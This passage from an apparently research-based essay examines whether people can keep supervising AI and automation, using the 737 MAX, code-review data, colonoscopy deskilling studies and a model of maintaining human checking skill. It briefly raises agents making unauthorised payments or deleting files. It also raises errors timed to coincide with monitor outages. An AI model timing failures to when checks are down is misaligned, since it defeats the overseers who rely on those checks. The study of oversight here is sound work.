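He and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people at this company supervised the work less closely, but not that their supervision began to fail. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and paid for AI tools without usage limits, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

Projects whose code is public show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from public AI research and development projects. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by about half since early 2024, on all types of change. This drop could reflect less attention from reviewers, but the rate would also fall if changes became longer and reviewers wrote as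 many comments on each as before.

### Where the comparison with a cockpit breaks down

Code reviewers have far more time to act than the pilots of the 737 MAX did. They can run the program, ask a colleague and come back to a pull request the next day. If they approve a bad change, someone can often reverse it. The first officer of Lion Air 610 had less than a minute to act after MCAS first activated under his control.

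Bainbridge would have thought this difference important. She ended her paper by observing that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers" but are less effective when time is short. She also favoured shutting a process down where this causes little loss, which is often true of stopping an agent.

Letting work wait largely removes the time pressure on any single decision, but it doesn't add reviewers. If AI doubles the number of changes, a company can double the hours it spends on review, spend less time on each change, or let changes pile up and lose some of the gain. The company that He and colleagues studied handed much of the work to software. Its reviewers were under pressure from a target that managers could relax, whereas nobody can give a pilot in a dive more time.

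Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, so reviewing them afterwards is too late. Mitchell and colleagues mention agents that could delete files, leak sensitive information or make unauthorised payments. A person has to stop such an action before it happens, so they need to check it properly before approving it. People are probably less likely to do this if they also have to approve every harmless step, so it may be safer to interrupt them only for the actions that matter most.

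A reviewer who couldn't have written a change may lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with it, even with extra time. How often this happens depends on how often the agent is actually better than its supervisor.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that AI systems have overtaken human experts on many narrow, well-specified tasks, but that people are still better at others, such as keeping long projects reliably on course. Several of the test results they cite are from 2025 or earlier, and they acknowledge that the human lead has been shrinking.

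Where people still do the task better, Bainbridge's premise doesn't apply, and a supervisor can check the work as a senior colleague would. A supervisor would do best to accept every decision of a machine that was always better, but when the machine is better at only some tasks, the supervisor has to know which decisions to accept. People seem to be poor at this. According to Margondai and colleagues, in experiments a person and an AI system together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used older and simpler AI, and their results vary widely, so they are only a rough guide to work with current agents.

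### Software as the monitor

If people can't keep up, other software could do the monitoring, but that brings back Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm isn't working.

The redesigned MCAS is encouraging because it compares two sensors, a check far simpler than most of the systems it could protect. Engineers can examine and test this check on the ground for as long as they like. People still supervise the machine this way, but they do the work in advance, under the conditions in which Bainbridge thought people solve problems well.

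Automatic checks work when failure has a simple sign, such as two angle-of-attack vanes that give different readings. Faulty code often has no such sign. Tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, and a more thorough automatic reviewer may itself be an AI system whose judgements people find hard to check.

A second checker helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 per cent of errors. Only 1 per cent will get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 per cent will if they miss the same errors. An AI reviewer built much like the AI that wrote the code might share some of its blind spots, so a company can't assume the 1 per cent figure.

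It is also unclear whether AI review has relieved the people who use it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers and interviews with some of them. The survey results don't support the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much to review. The interviews suggest that the causation may run the other way, with teams turning to AI review because they are overloaded. One developer said he sometimes just looked at the code an AI comment referred to and came to his own conclusion.

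*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to address Bainbridge's question about the alarm. In the model, an organisation uses an automatic checker alongside human experts and decides how much to spend on keeping the experts in practice. The better the checker, the less human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on practice. It knows that the experts' skills will fade, but judges that maintaining them isn't worth the cost.

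Their numerical illustration compares the least and most informative checkers:

| Errors detected | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When the checker first becomes unavailable | 75.0% | 21.5% |

These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from any real organisation. They show how a better alarm could leave people less able to cope without it. Gan and Gan add that, in the model, the organisation begins retraining at once and the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten time periods.

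The better checker could still be the right choice. A simple calculation from the table suggests that it would catch more errors overall unless it was unavailable nearly a fifth of the time, even without counting the benefit of retraining. But the calculation assumes that errors arrive evenly. In applying their model to AI safety, Gan and Gan raise the possibility that errors could be timed to interruptions, in which case a good average catch rate would offer little protection.

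An organisation can prepare for the checker failing by setting a minimum share of errors that its people must be able to catch without it. In the illustration, keeping that share at half or more during any interruption adds about 15 per cent to costs with the best checker. Accepting more false alarms also helps. Letting reviewers wrongly flag 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent raises the share of errors they catch when the checker first fails from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, without extra training.

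All of this depends on somebody knowing that the checker has failed. Gan and Gan note that code can compile even when a scanner has failed to analyse it, so people may carry on as if it had been checked. They recommend regular detection tests, which can reveal both silent failures of the checker and people's readiness to accept whatever it passes. An organisation could run such a test by planting known errors. Bainbridge objected to making a computer fail on purpose because operators would stop trusting it. That objection has less force here if the organisation tells reviewers about the planted errors afterwards, because planting them doesn't make the system they rely on any less reliable.

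## Loss of skill among people who work with AI

The disuse thesis gives organisations a reason to doubt that the people they rely on to catch their AI's mistakes will stay good at it. If people keep an ability only by using it, experts who hand a task to AI should get worse at doing it unaided. Bainbridge also held that people build knowledge only by using it, which implies that newcomers who start out with AI may never become good at the task. Her remark about plants "riding on" their operators' earlier skills suggests that the effect could be delayed. Supervision could look adequate for years because the first supervisors learned the work before the automation arrived, then get worse as they retire.

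### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the large bowel for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). AI software can analyze the same video and draw a box around anything suspicious. A standard measure of the doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

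Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then, as part of a randomised trial, used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, with nearly 28 years' experience on average, carried out all of them. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

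Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the cause is still uncertain. A before-and-after comparison combines the effects of everything that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations almost doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences missing from the records. The trial's random assignment doesn't solve this, because it determined which days had AI after the software was introduced, not which doctors were exposed to it.

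The study also lacks data on withdrawal time, the time each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, Zhou (2025) points out that differences in this time could have affected detection considerably. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls. Some of that may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

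The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. In the later period, examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3 per cent, lower than the 28.4 per cent the same doctors had achieved unaided before the software arrived. If the doctors had only become less attentive, AI should have made up for some of that. However, the gap between the two rates is small enough to be chance.

Even if AI did cause the fall, disuse is an odd explanation for it. The doctors kept working unaided, and did 648 diagnostic examinations without AI in the later period, not counting those the researchers left out while the doctors got used to the software. These figures exclude screening, so their total unaided practice may have fallen further. But it seems unlikely that people with decades of experience would lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months through disuse.

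Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was looking for polyps. This would be a change of habit, and it might reverse quickly once the doctors no longer expected help.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to that idea. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

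| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24 per cent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 per cent higher. The odds in the Polish study fell by about 31 per cent. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but a smaller one remains possible.

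The trial has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary improvement over time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and people who get little from a tool may not depend on it.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. The evidence that experts lose skill by working with AI is therefore weaker than the evidence for airline pilots, who seem to lose some precision when they rarely fly by hand.

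### Newcomers

Newcomers are easier to study, because researchers can decide at random who learns with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a programming library none of them knew. All of them had used Python, the language Trio is written for, regularly for at least a year. Only some of them had an AI assistant. After two coding tasks, everyone took a quiz on the library.

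The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance, so on average they learned less without clearly working faster. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and fixing faults in code. Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work, notes that people will need the skill to catch errors to oversee AI.

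This is better evidence of cause than the Polish study, but it covers only a short period of learning, so it can't show whether the AI group would eventually have caught up. Participants used the assistant in six different ways, and how much they learned varied among them.

School pupils showed a similar pattern in an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, as described in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026). Pupils with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems than their classmates, but after the researchers withdrew the tutor, those pupils scored lower than classmates who had never had it.

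But some people learn more with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three new endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained group had a detection rate of 35.5 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for the others. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, each group had only three doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

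If the result holds up, the likely reason is that the trainee still steers the camera and searches the bowel himself. The software marks what he has overlooked with a box on the screen, giving him the immediate feedback that Bainbridge thought essential for building knowledge. A programmer who asks an assistant for finished code, by contrast, gets the answer without having tried to find it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) draws the same distinction between AI that replaces practice and AI that adds to it. Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entry lists of two contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results were consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to add to their practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute. The study is observational, so other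 differences between the users could explain the results. The distinction is still useful in practice, because two programmers can produce equally good work with AI and differ greatly in what they can do without it.

Self-reports can't settle whether people who work with AI lose skill. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and they described learning new skills. In *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025) analysed online posts by designers, who worried about losing skills. Neither study tested people's skills without AI, and Gillen's airline pilots had rated their own flying higher than their simulator results justified.

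### Skills learned before AI

Hardly anyone has tested whether today's supervisors rely on skills they learned before they worked with AI. The 19 Polish doctors had almost certainly learned to find adenomas without AI, and most of the reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied had presumably learned to review code without it. At that company, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed steady. The results from these two groups are weak evidence of how people who have always worked with AI will perform in the same jobs.

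A fair test would compare people at the same career stage who learned with and without AI, and have both groups find errors unaided. The study of new endoscopists was a small version of this test, and the AI-trained group did better. The result may be the opposite for people who learn with coding agents, because the agents take over more of the work.

An organisation can also run out of earlier skills without anyone retiring. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely too heavily on AI when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. The engineers in the Trio experiment knew Python but were beginners with the library. People can become beginners again in the same job when their field's tools change every few years.

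### Which losses matter

Losing a skill is a safety problem only if someone will need that skill when the machine fails. It would matter little if pilots of the redesigned 737 MAX became slower at countering repeated nose-down trim from MCAS, but they still need to be able to fly with unreliable airspeed readings.

Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts soon enough. For example, a clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy if its detection software breaks down. But postponing examinations doesn't help with adenomas that the software misses while it appears to be working, which the doctor still has to find.

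People may learn a skill they need by practising one they don't otherwise need. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group also did worse at reading code and finding faults in it, which programmers would still have to do if AI wrote their routine code. If people learn to check work mainly by doing it, a company that hands the work to AI can't assume its staff will still be able to check it.

People may not need to keep doing all their old work to maintain their skills. Gan and Gan suggest that simulations or exercises in diagnosis could give them the practice they used to get from routine production. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for some specific skills. An organisation would have to find out for each task whether exercises can supply the variety of ordinary work.

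### Lost or never taught

Someone who fails without the machine has not necessarily lost a skill. The Lion Air crew could not have forgotten how to deal with MCAS, because nobody had told them it existed. When people work with AI, it is also easy to mistake other problems for lost skill. If an engineer can't find a fault in code that an agent wrote, his debugging may have become rusty, or he may never have learned the library the code uses. He may also be a good debugger who doesn't know how this agent tends to go wrong, or who hasn't followed what it did over the past hour.

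More practice helps only when a skill has faded from disuse. An engineer who never learned a code library needs teaching, and one who lost track of what an AI agent did needs a better record of its work. Research on medical training and software, cited by Singh and colleagues, distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling" and "mis-skilling", or learning the wrong thing. Mis-skilling resembles what may have happened to 737 pilots who learned from everyday flying to ignore a turning trim wheel.

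Records of people's skills from before they used AI could show whether they had lost a skill or never had it, as early records could for the pilots, but few employers can create such records once everybody uses AI. Repeated tests from now on would at least show whether people already using AI are getting worse. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in different orders, so that other changes over time would not coincide with the introduction of the software.

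### Scheduled practice and tests

Bainbridge advised a short period of manual control in every shift, and some regulators require a minimum of recent practice. According to Gan and Gan, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

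These rules measure activity, which is only a rough guide to ability. A pilot can make three take-offs and landings and leave nearly all the flying in between to the autopilot. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but in 2016 a government auditor found that the agency could not easily determine how often they did. The nuclear rules are stronger because they also require an annual operating test and yearly practice of certain abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary.

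The colonoscopy evidence fits poorly with the simplest version of Bainbridge's advice, which is to give operators a short period of hands-on work each shift. The Polish doctors already had far more hands-on time than that. If AI made them worse anyway, regular unaided work was not enough to protect them, and if something else caused their performance to fall, the study gives no reason to prescribe more practice. The Trio experiment fits her advice better, since the people who did the work themselves learned more. Together, these results suggest that hands-on time is more valuable for people who are still learning than for experts who already get plenty of it.

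Other measures are meant to make people think before AI gives them an answer. Singh and colleagues list several, including requiring workers to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI, and requiring them to commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. The oil company Shell requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem before using AI on it. Committing to a judgement first gives people practice and feedback on every case. This suits quick judgements such as reading a scan, but when an agent produces a thousand lines of code, forming an independent answer could mean duplicating most of the work.

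Mitchell and colleagues want organisations that use agents to adopt such protocols. They summarise the danger as "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a stronger claim than the evidence on experts supports. Few of these protocols have been tested for their effect on supervisors' skill, so an organisation that adopts one should check whether it works.

An organisation could do so with the detection tests that Gan and Gan recommend, run without the automatic checker. Each reviewer's score is

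d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases wrongly flagged)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The second term prevents anyone from scoring well by flagging everything. A reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound cases scores about 1.6. Catching 90 per cent with the same false alarms would take a score of about 2.9. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can tell those two levels apart, but it is too imprecise to detect a small decline from one test to the next. An organisation would have to combine results from many people or wait longer between tests.

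It also needs some skill in reserve, because retraining takes time. Suppose people lose 10 per cent of their ability each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. To still have the minimum ability in the fourth month, they must start with 1/0.9³ times that amount, or about 37 per cent more. The loss rate is invented, and nobody yet has a reliable figure for people who check the work of AI.

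### Whether employers will pay for it

Practising a task reduces output, particularly when AI does the task better than the person practising. Singh and colleagues model an employer who decides how much to involve workers in a task at which the AI usually outperforms them. Involving workers more lowers production now but leaves them more skilled later. Singh and colleagues distinguish the AI's capability, which is how good its work is when it functions, from its reliability, which is how often it functions.

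If workers can't leave, the employer's only reason to involve them is to have a fallback. In the model, the employer involves the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to gain and turning their practice into a useful reserve costs the least. If workers can change jobs, they prefer employers who help them build skill, and the employer may instead focus on the most skilled of those still below the AI's level. The employer also has a reason to spend less, since a trained worker can take the skill elsewhere. Which effect is stronger depends on how much workers care about what a job will teach them.

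People need to take over from a more reliable system less often, which weakens one reason to pay for their practice. By that reasoning, and contrary to Bainbridge's final irony, an employer could sensibly spend less on training for a very reliable system, because a rare failure may cost it less than years of practice.

An organisation has less reason to maintain its workers' skill when other people bear the harm from failures. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, an organisation that pays for all the harm from missed errors keeps enough skill to catch 50 per cent of them when its checker first fails. One that pays for only 30 per cent of the harm keeps enough to catch 23 per cent. These results come from a model, but the incentive is familiar. Making the organisation liable for more of the harm would narrow the gap. A regulator could also set a minimum level of unaided performance, even where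 losing the skill would be cheaper for the organisation.
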